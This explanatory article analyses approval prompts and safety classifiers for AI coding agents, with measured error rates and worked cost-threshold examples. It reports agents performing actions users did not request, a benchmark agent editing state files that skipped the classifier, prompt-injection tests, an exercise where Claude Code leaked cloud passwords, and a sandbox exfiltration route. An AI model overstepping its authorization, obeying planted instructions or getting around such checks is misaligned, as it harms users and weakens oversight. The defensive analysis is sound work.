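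The classifier's instructions contain more than 20 rules about what to block, such as irreversible deletions, turning off logs and sending internal data to outsiders. The classifier must also treat anything the user did not ask for as unauthorized, so "clean up my branches" does not authorize deleting a whole batch.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output. A persuasive explanation could lead it to approve a bad call, and a tool's output may contain an attacker's instructions. But leaving these out gives the classifier less evidence. If the agent tries to cancel job "abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that name in a search or made it up. Anthropic also tested a version without the user's messages. It let through the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly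 requested.

### The error rates after each stage

Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It measured false negatives on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted, and on 1,000 invented attempts to leak data.

| Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions let through | 6.6% | 17% |
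| Data leaks let through | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first stage flagged, so it cannot catch any that the first stage missed. It removed about 95% of the false alarms but also released about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught. The 17% is approximate because it is based on only 52 actions.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, if a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

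### The cost ratio behind the second stage (author's calculation)

Whether the second stage is an improvement depends on how often actions are dangerous and how bad each error is. Suppose an agent proposes a million actions, and 1 in 1,000 is dangerous.

| | First stage alone | Both stages | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 84,915 | 3,996 | 80,919 fewer |
| Dangerous actions let through | 66 | 170 | 104 more |

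The second stage avoids about 780 false alarms for each additional miss. Accepting it is therefore right only if a miss costs less than about 780 false alarms. For any base rate π, the condition is

C_FN / C_FP < (0.081 / 0.104) × (1 − π) / π

where 0.081 is the fall in the false-positive rate and 0.104 is the rise in the false-negative rate. If 1 in 10,000 actions is dangerous, the limit is about 7,800 false alarms.

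The same result follows from the threshold rule. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the second stage releases 81,023 actions, of which 104 are dangerous, or about 1 in 780. Releasing them is right only if the threshold for blocking is higher than that probability. Anthropic's article gives neither a base rate nor a cost ratio, so the calculation shows what the company's choice implies under an assumed base rate, but not why the company made it.

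### When a block goes back to the agent

How much a false alarm disrupts an agent's work depends on what happens next. An approval prompt makes the agent wait for a person. When auto mode blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way without working around the block. For example, an agent blocked from deleting branches on a shared server could delete the local ones and list the others for the user. Anthropic says a false positive therefore leads to "a single retry", after which the agent usually finds another way.

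OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a separate agent reviews only actions that would cross the boundary of the sandbox, the restricted environment in which Codex works. After a denial, the main agent must find a materially safer path or stop and ask the user, according to OpenAI's documentation. Claw Times reports that inside OpenAI, Codex found a safer path without asking the user after more than half of the denials. Some of the other denials may have led Codex to ask the user.

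These two outcomes give a range for the threshold (author's calculation). Suppose a retry costs 5 cents in computing and delay. In the best case, the agent always finds a harmless alternative. In a worse case, half of the blocks lead to a question that costs 50 cents, and the user refuses only 13.6% of the dangerous calls, as the testers did in Anthropic's experiment. An average block then costs 30 cents and prevents about 57% of the harm. The table compares both cases with an ordinary prompt to the same inattentive user.

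| | Prompt | Block, half lead to a question | Block, agent always finds another way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for a $10,000 loss | 0.037% | 0.0053% | 0.0005% |
| Threshold for a $50 loss | 7.4% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Second stage is worthwhile if the average miss costs less than (base rate 1 in 1,000) | $2,860 | $411 | $39 |

The threshold for a block should therefore be lower than the threshold for a prompt, by a factor of seven in the worse case and more than 70 in the better one. Blocks that cause little disruption also weaken the case for the second stage, because the false alarms it removes matter less.

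But false alarms do more harm as they accumulate. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, or stops if it is running without a user. An agent would reach 20 false blocks after about 235 harmless actions on average with the first stage alone, and after about 5,000 with both stages. Without the second stage, many long sessions would return to manual approval, which auto mode was meant to replace. Dangerous actions may also be rarer than 1 in 1,000. If they are 1 in 10,000, the limits in the last row of the table are ten times as high.

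OpenAI's figures for Auto-review suggest a similar preference for few interruptions. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) reports that Auto-review approves 99.1% of the actions that reach it and catches 90.3% of overeager ones. It therefore misses 9.7% of overeager actions, which is its false-negative rate, and denies 0.9% of all the actions it reviews. Some of those denials were presumably correct. The two companies used different test cases, so the rates don't show which classifier is better.

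### Anthropic's later tests

In Anthropic's August 2026 experiment with paid testers, auto mode's 89% block rate did not fall as sessions grew longer.

The testers' decisions suggest that a human check after the classifier would add little. Auto mode let 116 of the 1,053 commands through, and the testers refused only six of those. They would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of auto mode's (author's calculation). Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's blocks would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

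However, the experiment tested only dangerous commands, so it did not measure how often the classifier blocks safe ones. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic did not publish a false-positive rate alongside the 89%, and the 0.4% comes from an earlier version of the classifier.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company in London, tested Anthropic's classifier by inserting invented attacks into records of real coding sessions. It showed Anthropic some of the attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Extra information can reduce both errors, while a stricter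 instruction usually reduces one and increases the other. Anthropic didn't report in its article how many harmless actions each version blocked, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from blocking more actions overall.

Anthropic used a model to grade real sessions that its safety system had flagged, including sessions in auto mode. The model scored the severity of any harm separately from how explicitly the user had requested the action. Severe harm from actions the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 2.4% of flagged auto-mode sessions, compared with 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

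This comparison uses real work, but the selection of sessions could explain part of the gap. If each mode produced 24 harmful sessions, but the safety system flagged 1,000 auto-mode sessions and only 380 manual ones, the rates of harm among flagged sessions would be 2.4% and 6.3%. The system might flag more auto-mode sessions if, for example, it reacted to attempts that the classifier then blocked. Users also choose their mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and users who follow that advice do their riskiest work in manual mode. On the other hand, auto mode allows longer sessions, which give the agent more opportunities to do harm.

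Blocks in real use are also hard to interpret without knowing how many were correct. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of sessions contain at least one block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. But at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless calls to the classifier has about a 10% chance of a false block (author's calculation).

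For the last of these tests, Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to try 72 planted-instruction attacks ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with all permission checks off, so there was almost nothing left for the classifier to stop. Against OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded when the model had full access and 5.83% when Auto-review was on. Auto-review thus prevented about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, far below the 99.3% catch rate for planted instructions in OpenAI's own tests. The browser tools in this test lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's own browser extension, and OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

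Anthropic ran or commissioned all of these tests of its own product. Willison wrote that he would like more independent confirmation of the result on planted instructions.

### An independent test with ambiguous requests

Independent researchers had already tested auto mode in April 2026, with much worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that auto mode let through 81.0% of dangerous actions and blocked 19.8% of harmless ones.

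Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work: canceling computing jobs, deleting branches, restarting services and deleting stored files. Each request permits the agent to act on certain targets but not on others with very similar names. When asked to "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", for instance, the agent may cancel `job-dev-4812-a` but not `job-dev-4812-s`. An action counted as dangerous if it affected any target outside the permitted set. Claude Code attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them were dangerous.

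| Actions | Number | Dangerous actions let through | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 253 | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Shell commands and others that the classifier checked | 160 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| File edits that skipped the classifier | 93 | 100% | 0% |

File edits account for part of the difference from Anthropic's 17%. In the test environment, files in the project folder recorded which jobs and stored objects existed. When the agent could not find the proper command for deleting an object, it often edited the file instead, and auto mode allowed the edit without checking it. Such edits caused 51 of the 115 misses. In effect, auto mode labels the editing tool "safe" everywhere inside the project folder, which leads to the same error as a host relying on a false label. The exemption makes sense for ordinary source code but is riskier in projects where a file controls live servers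 or data, because the edit may do harm before anyone reviews it.

The 70.3% for actions that did reach the classifier has a different cause. Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work, whereas Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. To tell the two jobs for ticket 4812 apart, the classifier may need information about who owns them, which is in the t 'tools' output that it does not receive. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between 81% and 17% to the different workloads and say the two rates are not directly comparable.

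In the benchmark, the classifier also flagged more actions as dangerous when the stakes were higher. Half of the requests concerned low-impact targets, such as a development queue, and the other half concerned shared or live ones. On the high-impact targets, the false-negative rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, while the false-positive rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. This shift is consistent with the cost rule, under which a larger possible loss calls for a lower threshold. But the classifier still missed about three in four dangerous actions on these targets, so a lower threshold did not make up for the information it lacked.

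Auto mode made little difference to the outcome. The agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks without affecting a forbidden target, compared with 38 when the same model ran with all checks off.

The study may overstate the false-positive rate, because the agent sometimes retried a blocked command piece by piece and the researchers counted each blocked piece. They also ran each request only once, with one model, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since April. The study is good evidence that auto mode failed in one kind of hard case, but it can't be used to estimate how often such cases arise in ordinary use.

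### Judging a command by its effects

Some commands, like `python3 setup.py`, don't show their effects in their text, however clear the user's request is. Suppose a user asks an agent to remove temporary build files and recompile the program, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. A file in the project defines what `clean` does, so it can delete only temporary files in one project and the source code in another. An approver that reads only the command can't tell which it will delete.

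*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPER, a system that runs an agent's command before deciding whether to approve it. CAPER saves a copy of the agent's isolated environment, then runs the command with the network switched off. It gives a language model a short report of the effects, such as which files changed and whether the command read a password. CAPER keeps the changes if the model approves, and otherwise restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

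To measure both errors, the researchers created 102 pairs of tasks, each with a dangerous version and a safe one. Both versions have the same request and command, but in the dangerous version the tool that the command runs also deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone.

| What decides | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No approval step | 71.6% | none |
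| Auto mode, with substitute models | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| CAPER's model, conversation only | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| CAPER's model, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| CAPER's model, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the report of effects, CAPER's model could prevent most of the harm only by blocking most of the safe twins too. Asking a model to predict the effects from the command and the project's files reduced the harm further, but the approver rejected harmless tools just as often. Observing the effects removed nearly all the false alarms. In *ToolGuardian*, by contrast, adding the source code to the evidence increased rejections of harmless tools. CAPER's report describes what one command did, so its model can compare that with what the user asked for and doesn't have to allow for everything a tool might do.

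Wu and colleagues measured the 62.7% harm rate for auto mode by running the official Claude Code program with another company's model as the agent and a third company's model as the classifier, so it doesn't describe what Claude Code's users get. They also replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier with CAPER while keeping the same two models, which makes the comparison more informative about the method. Harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% and false blocks from 3.9% to 2.0%.

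The paired tasks also favor CAPER, because the researchers designed them so that nothing in the request or the command reveals the danger. On SABER, an existing benchmark of 682 tasks with more varied harms, the differences were smaller. Without approval, harm occurred in 19.7% of tasks, compared with 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with CAPER. Wu and colleagues report no false-block rate for SABER.

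CAPER's check takes about three seconds per command, much less than most people would need to judge the command's effects. But it can undo only changes inside the isolated environment. It can't recall a message that has been delivered, so it cuts off the network, even though many useful commands need it. It checks only shell commands, so it would not cover an MCP tool that deletes records on a remote server. Malicious code could also detect the trial run and delay its harmful actions. The approver must also interpret the report well. When a weaker model was the approver, showing it the observed effects cut false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

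### Telling permitted actions from forbidden ones

Some actions have the same effects whether or not they are allowed. A refund from an employee's account moves the same amount of money before and after a manager withdraws the employee's authority, so a classifier has to work out who has permission instead of relying on the effects. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether classifiers can do this.

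In one part of the study, the researchers took 1,215 access requests from public examples for OpenFGA and Cedar, two systems that enforce written access rules. The systems' decisions, 767 to allow and 448 to forbid, served as the correct answers. The researchers tested two general-purpose models, Qwen3.5-9B and the larger Qwen3.5-27B, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a model made for checking content against a policy. They also calculated what would happen if two reviewers both had to approve a request.

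| Reviewer | Forbidden requests approved | Permitted requests not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 261 (58.3%) | 111 (14.5%) |
| Large model | 1 (0.2%) | 10 (1.3%) |
| Safeguard | 12 (2.7%) | 179 (23.3%) |
| Small and large models | 1 (0.2%) | 119 (15.5%) |
| Large model and Safeguard | 0 | 181 (23.6%) |

The large model was much better than the small one on both errors, so a better classifier can avoid much of the tradeoff. The large model's only wrong approval let a user view a folder because he owned a document inside it. Safeguard's mistakes were mostly refusals, such as denying a user access to an expense report she had submitted.

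Adding Safeguard to the large model removes its one wrong approval but blocks another 171 permitted requests. For this set of requests, the second reviewer is worthwhile only if a wrong approval is more than 171 times as bad as a wrong refusal. That threshold rises as forbidden requests become rarer, reaching about 100,000 by Jing and colleagues' formula if 1 in 1,000 requests is forbidden. The 100,000 figure depends on a single wrong approval, so a slightly different set of requests could change it greatly. Adding the large model to the small one, by contrast, removes 260 wrong approvals and blocks only eight more permitted requests. When 1 in 1,000 requests is forbidden, this is worthwhile if a wrong approval is more than about 18 times as bad as a wrong refusal (author's calculation), although the large model alone would do better still.

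A classifier can also appear safe because it fails to give a usable answer. In another part of the study, the researchers asked the small model to justify each decision in a structured format, and the system blocked any action whose review it could not read. None of the 80 forbidden actions ran, which looks like a false-negative rate of zero. But 125 of the 160 reviews were unreadable, and only 10 of the 80 permitted actions ran. When the researchers forced the model to use the format, still none of the forbidden actions ran, and 71 of the permitted ones did.

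## How can a team choose a threshold and check it when dangerous cases are rare?

Suppose an online shop gives its staff an agent with 40 tools, and a small team has to decide which tools should trigger an approval prompt. The numbers in this example are invented, but a real team would need to estimate the same quantities.

### A catalog of 40 tools

The team first sorts the tools by the worst harm a call could plausibly do. For each group, it then estimates L, the average loss from a harmful call, and p, the probability that a given call is one the user would have refused. A prompt costs c = $0.50, as before. The team assumes that its staff refuse a fraction r = 10% of harmful calls, less than the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers refused. A prompt is worthwhile when p exceeds c / (rL), so each group's threshold is $5 divided by L.

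| Group | Tools | Calls per session | Average loss (L) | Threshold | Estimated p | Prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only read the shop's records | 18 | 120 | $1 | over 100% | 1% | No |
| Make changes that are easy to reverse | 9 | 28 | $20 | 25% | 1% | No |
| Can destroy work that staff must redo | 5 | 6 | $500 | 1% | 0.5% | No |
| Send messages or money | 4 | 4 | $2,000 | 0.25% | 1% | Yes |
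| Run any query or command | 2 | 40 | $100,000 | 0.005% | 0.01% | Yes |
| Delete customer data for good | 2 | 2 | $100,000 | 0.005% | 0.1% | Yes |

Eight tools trigger prompts, and an average session of 200 calls contains 46 of them.

The team estimates p for the fifth group, `execute_sql` and `run_command`, by multiplying two figures that are easier to judge. About one in 20 calls to these tools changes anything important, and the team guesses that users would have refused one in 500 of those changes.

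The team can check its estimates of p against its own history. If they are right, the last two groups together should produce a harmful call about once in 170 sessions, so a shop that has run 1,000 sessions should have had about six. The chance of having had none would be about 0.25%. If the shop has recorded none, the estimates are probably too high, unless some losses went unnoticed.

### When an estimate is wrong by a factor of ten

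The threshold depends on the product r × L, so a tenfold error in either has the same effect. A team can most easily see which labels would change by comparing each group's expected loss per call, p × L, with the $5 at which a prompt becomes worthwhile.

| Group | Expected loss per call | r or L is ten times lower | As estimated | r or L is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only read | $0.01 | No prompt | No prompt | No prompt |
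| Easy to reverse | $0.20 | No prompt | No prompt | No prompt |
| Work to redo | $2.50 | No prompt | No prompt | Prompt |
| Messages or money | $20 | No prompt | Prompt | Prompt |
| Any query or command | $10 | No prompt | Prompt | Prompt |
| Delete customer data | $100 | Prompt | Prompt | Prompt |
| Prompts per session | | 2 | 46 | 52 |

For 29 of the 40 tools, the label is the same in all three columns, so a rough estimate is good enough. The team should spend its time on the other 11.

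It could measure r by occasionally showing staff a prompt with a dangerous-looking command that does nothing, as in Anthropic's experiment. If staff refused 5 of 50 such prompts, the 95% interval for r would run from about 4% to 21%. The expected loss that justifies a prompt would then be between about $2.30 and $12. At $2.30, the five tools that can destroy work would need prompts, but at $12, `execute_sql` and `run_command` would not. Fifty planted prompts would therefore rule out a tenfold error but would not settle whether those two tools need prompts.

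### A limit on prompts

A user who sees 46 prompts in a session is close to the point where Anthropic's testers refused only about 5% of dangerous commands. The team therefore sets a limit of ten prompts per session. No study supports that exact number, so the team should treat it as a starting point.

To stay within the limit, the team assigns prompts to the groups in order of expected loss per call, starting with the highest. The tools that delete customer data use two prompts, and those that send messages or money use four. `execute_sql` and `run_command` come next, but they would add 40 prompts. Because a fixed label applies to every call, the team can't prompt for only the four most dangerous ones. It must therefore raise the cut-off from $5 to just above $10, which lets both tools run without a prompt.

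At a catch rate of 10%, the 40 prompts would prevent $40 of expected loss and cost $20 of staff time, so dropping them would leave the shop $20 worse off per session. If seeing 46 prompts lowered staff's catch rate to 5%, the 40 prompts would only break even, and they would also make staff less attentive to the other six.

A team that limits the average number of prompts per session should also count the prompts in its busiest sessions, because a busy session may contain three times as many refunds as a normal one.

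### Lowering the costs before moving the threshold

When staff refuse only 10% of harmful calls, a prompt that costs $0.50 and barely justifies that cost prevents about $0.50 of expected loss and leaves $4.50. Most tools that need a prompt therefore also need a better safeguard. Several changes to the tools would make the limit of ten easy to meet.

| Change | Prompts per session afterwards |
|---|---|
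| None | 46 |
| Split `execute_sql` into a reading and a writing tool | 27 |
| Run `run_command` in a sandbox | 8 |
| Make deleted customer data recoverable for 30 days | 6 |

A team can reduce prompts by splitting a tool that mixes safe and dangerous calls. If 19 of the 20 calls to `execute_sql` in a session only read data, the team can replace it with `query_sql`, which needs no prompt, and `change_sql`, which does. One prompt then protects against the same loss as 20 did before. The team should give `query_sql` a read-only database login, because otherwise a query that changes data could run without a prompt. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* notes that a company can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more widely than one that can write to a live system. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, has a folder setting that lets it read and write files but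 not delete them.

A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. If 19 of the 20 daily uses of `run_command` stay inside the project folder, they can run there without a prompt, and the host prompts the user only for the one that needs to access something outside it.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that a sandbox for Claude Code's shell commands reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. The sandbox lets the agent change files only in its working folder and contact only approved network addresses. The operating system enforces these limits on any program a command starts, so a harmless-looking script can't escape them. Both limits are necessary because an agent with open network access could send out a password file, and one with access to every file could change the system to get around the network limit.

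Anthropic repeated the 84% figure in its later article. It has not published the number of sessions, the period or the comparison behind the figure, so it isn't clear whether the same people did the same work with and without the sandbox. Fewer prompts also don't necessarily mean less harm. In another article, Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance because users have to configure each new capability.

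A sandbox's main advantage is that it works even when reviewers and classifiers fail. In an internal exercise in February 2026, Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that included sending cloud passwords to an outside address. The agent sent them in 24 of 25 repetitions. A classifier that looks for actions the user didn't request would have little basis for flagging this, since the employee had pasted in the instructions. Blocking access to the password file or the outside address would have stopped the leak.

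But the limits must be narrow. Claude Cowork's sandbox allowed traffic to Anthropic's servers, which the product needs. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could use this route to get the agent to upload the user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic now accepts only requests that carry the session's own credentials.

If deleted customer data stays recoverable for 30 days, a wrong deletion costs perhaps $100 when somebody notices it in time and still $100,000 when nobody does. If 1% go unnoticed, the average loss falls to about $1,100 and the expected loss per call to $1.10, so the two deletion tools no longer need a prompt. If more than about 5% go unnoticed, the tools still need one. To help staff notice wrong deletions in time, the team should send them a daily list of deletions, which takes far less attention than a prompt before each one.

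A preview shows what a call would do before it happens, such as the finished email and its recipients. It doesn't reduce the number of prompts, but it can raise the catch rate. Suppose previews for the four messages and payments in a session double the time per prompt and raise the catch rate from 10% to 30%. The prompts then cost $4 instead of $2 and prevent $24 of loss instead of $8. This benefit depends on a person seeing the preview, and some servers in the audit by Yao and colleagues let the model confirm it instead.

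Even after these changes, the single call to `change_sql` has an expected loss of $200, and a prompt prevents only $20 of it. A nightly backup that the tool cannot delete would prevent $190 of that loss if it reduced the average loss to $5,000. The remaining $10 would still justify a prompt.

### Why a threshold can act in steps

In the original catalog, any cut-off between $2.50 and $10 gives the same labels and 46 prompts. A cut-off just above $10 gives six prompts. Because the team has only six groups, most small changes to the cut-off have no effect, but a few have a large one.

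*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a working system. POLAR scores a proposed tool call from 0 to 1 according to how well later calls could undo it. The scores come from a hand-written list of which tools can reverse which others and what would be lost, such as a rebooking fee. If undoing takes several steps, the weakest one sets the score. POLAR blocks calls that score below 0.80.

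The researchers collected 979 plans that POLAR had admitted, and these had only four different scores.

| Score | Plans | How the action can be undone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 372 | Another tool reverses it exactly |
| 0.990 | 291 | It can be reversed while some condition holds |
| 0.855 | 211 | At a small loss |
| 0.810 | 105 | At a larger loss |

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.81 would block none of these plans. Any threshold from 0.82 to 0.85 would block the same 105 plans (10.7%), so debating whether 0.83 or 0.84 is safer would be pointless. Thresholds of 0.90 and 0.95 would both block the same 316 (32.3%).

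The steps can also occur at different thresholds for different kinds of work. In a separate run of 996 decisions, Kang and colleagues counted how often at least one way of undoing the action met each threshold. When the threshold rose from 0.80 to 0.85, that share fell from 36.6% to 17.6% for airline tasks but stayed at 100% for retail tasks. A team that tested only on retail tasks would have missed the drop.

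The researchers also varied the loss weights, which set how much an imperfect undo lowers the score. Across 58 combinations, POLAR's measured effect on task reward (a score from 0 to 1 for completing tasks correctly) changed by at most 0.053 from its value at the original weights, which is within the standard error of the original result. The steps may partly explain this stability, since a new weight affects a decision only if it moves a score across 0.80. The test covered one model and weights near the original ones, so it doesn't show that the original weights were right.

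Task reward is also a poor guide for choosing a threshold. In the airline tasks, POLAR raised one model's reward by 0.080 in one experiment, while a version that blocked almost every change raised it by 0.087. The difference is too small to rank the two versions. But because a near-total block did about as well, a team can't tell from the reward whether POLAR is stopping the right calls. The team needs test cases that people have labeled as dangerous or harmless to check that.

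### How many dangerous cases a test needs

Suppose the shop adds a classifier that catches all 30 dangerous calls in a test. Its true miss rate could still be almost 10%. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of catching all n independent cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. With m at 10% and n at 30, that chance is about 4%, so a perfect result would be unlikely but plausible.

Statisticians usually rule out a miss rate if it would produce a result at least as good as the observed one less than 5% of the time. By that standard, a team that tests n dangerous cases and finds no misses can rule out miss rates above about 3/n. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 dangerous cases with no misses, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. With one miss, the team needs about 470 cases to show that the rate is below 1%.

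Anthropic's reported miss rate of 17% for Claude Code's auto mode is similarly uncertain because it comes from only 52 real overeager actions, with about nine misses. The true rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30% (95% interval, author's calculation). Measuring a rate near 17% to within three percentage points would take about 600 cases.

These formulas apply only to independent cases. In the Trajectory Labs test of auto mode, 72 attacks failed ten times each. If all 720 attempts were independent, that would rule out success rates above about 0.4%. But an attack that fails once will probably fail the same way again. If all ten repetitions always gave the same result, the test would contain only 72 independent cases, and the upper limit on the success rate would be about 4%. A team that writes 300 versions of "delete the customer table" has the same problem.

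### Why accuracy misleads, and how to correct a test set

The shop has to add dangerous cases to its test set because it can't collect 300 by waiting for them. It estimates that the tools with the largest possible losses produce one harmful call in about 170 sessions, so 300 would take about 50,000 sessions.

When dangerous calls are rare, accuracy (the share of all decisions that are correct) mostly measures how a classifier treats harmless ones. The table adds accuracy to the earlier example of a million actions in auto mode, of which 1 in 1,000 is dangerous (author's calculation).

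| Policy | Accuracy | Dangerous actions let through |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode's first stage alone | 91.5% | 66 |
| Both stages | 99.6% | 170 |
| Allow everything | 99.9% | 1,000 |

The policy with no protection is the most accurate. A team should therefore report the false-negative and false-positive rates separately.

Adding dangerous cases to a test set lets a team measure the false-negative rate, but it distorts any figure calculated from both dangerous and harmless cases. Suppose the shop's test set has 300 dangerous calls and 700 harmless ones. The classifier catches 270 of the dangerous calls and wrongly flags 14 of the harmless ones, so 95% of its alarms in the test are correct. To estimate that percentage in real use, the team must weight each test case by the number of real calls it represents. Suppose a million real calls include 1,000 dangerous ones. Each dangerous test case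 then represents about 3.3 real calls, and each harmless one about 1,430. The classifier would raise 900 correct alarms and 19,980 false ones, so only about 4% of its alarms would be correct.

Yao and colleagues used such weights in their audit. Each of the 800 repositories they drew at random represents about 22 repositories, while each of the 200 most popular represents only itself. Flagged tools that seemed to require a person's approval are rare, so they examined all of them in these repositories, but only a sample of the unprotected ones. Some of the unprotected tools they examined therefore represent about 120 tools each, while some of the protected ones represent only themselves. Large weights make an estimate less certain because one misjudged tool can count as much as a hundred others.

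Reweighting corrects the proportions of a test set but can't add a kind of danger that is missing from it. Anthropic's 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. If those are also harder for a classifier to recognize, the true miss rate is higher than 17%. The benchmark by Ji and colleagues has the opposite bias, because it consists of deliberately ambiguous requests. A team should include both ordinary and hard cases and report the results for each separately.

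### Checking the tools labeled safe

Checking the tools labeled dangerous can only find over-labeling, though it's natural to start with them because they are fewer and cause the complaints. If Yao and colleagues had examined only the flagged tools in their 40 fully listed repositories, they would have missed 265 destructive ones.

The shop can check its whole catalog. At ten minutes per tool, 40 tools take less than seven hours. A large registry has to take a random sample, and its false-negative rate could be high even if the sample contains no dangerous tools. Suppose a registry has labeled 9,000 tools safe and 1,000 dangerous, and 800 of the tools labeled dangerous really are. Reviewers check 300 of the "safe" tools by hand and find no dangerous ones. By the rule above, at most about 1% of the "safe" tools are dangerous. But that could still be 90 tools, and a registry that missed 90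 dangerous tools and caught 800 would have a false-negative rate of about 10%. To show that this rate is below 1%, the reviewers would have to check about 2,550 "safe" tools without finding a dangerous one.

Two people should label each sampled tool separately and then discuss their differences, because reasonable people disagree about what counts as dangerous. The team can also test its labeling method on tools whose correct labels it already knows. Yao and colleagues edited the code of 20 destructive tools to give each a known kind of confirmation, sometimes hiding the important change in a helper function, and then checked whether their language models detected the changes. The shop could hide a deletion in a copy of its `sync_orders` tool and see whether its reviewers or software still label the copy safe.

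### What to log to find over-labeled tools

Users rarely report a needless prompt, so the team has to look for over-labeling in its logs. The most useful measures for each tool are the share of prompts that users approve, the time they take to decide, and the number of users who have added a rule to stop the prompts.

Claude Code can export all three. According to Anthropic's monitoring documentation, Claude Code records whether each call was accepted or rejected and whether the decision came from a setting, a temporary or permanent approval by the user, or a refusal. If a company turns on tracing, a separate record shows how long each call waited for permission.

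The record of tool results in these logs covers only calls that ran, so an approval rate based on it would always be 100%. Refusals appear in a separate record of decisions. The team should also leave out calls that a setting approved automatically, because no user saw a prompt for them. The names of most MCP tools appear in the records of tool results only if the company turns on detailed logging. Without the names, the team can't tell an over-labeled tool from a dangerous one on the same server. Waiting times include time when users were on breaks, so the median is more informative than the average.

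Suppose the shop's logs show the following after three months with 20 staff.

| Tool | Prompts | Approved | Median wait | Staff who added an allow-rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `issue_refund` | 400 | 93% | 9 seconds | 1 |
| `send_receipt` | 400 | 100% | 1.1 seconds | 14 |
| `change_sql` | 250 | 99.6% | 1.3 seconds | 9 |

Staff evidently read the prompts for `issue_refund` and refuse some of them, so those prompts are worth keeping. The other two tools look like they are labeled too dangerous, because staff approve nearly every call within about a second and many have turned the prompts off.

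The team then reads the code of both tools. `send_receipt` can only send a standard receipt to the address on the order, so a wrong call costs a few dollars, not the $2,000 assumed for its group, and the team can remove its prompt. `change_sql` can still erase the customer table, so its label is correct. But the quick approvals and new rules show that its prompt gives almost no protection, so the shop needs the nightly backup more urgently than it thought.
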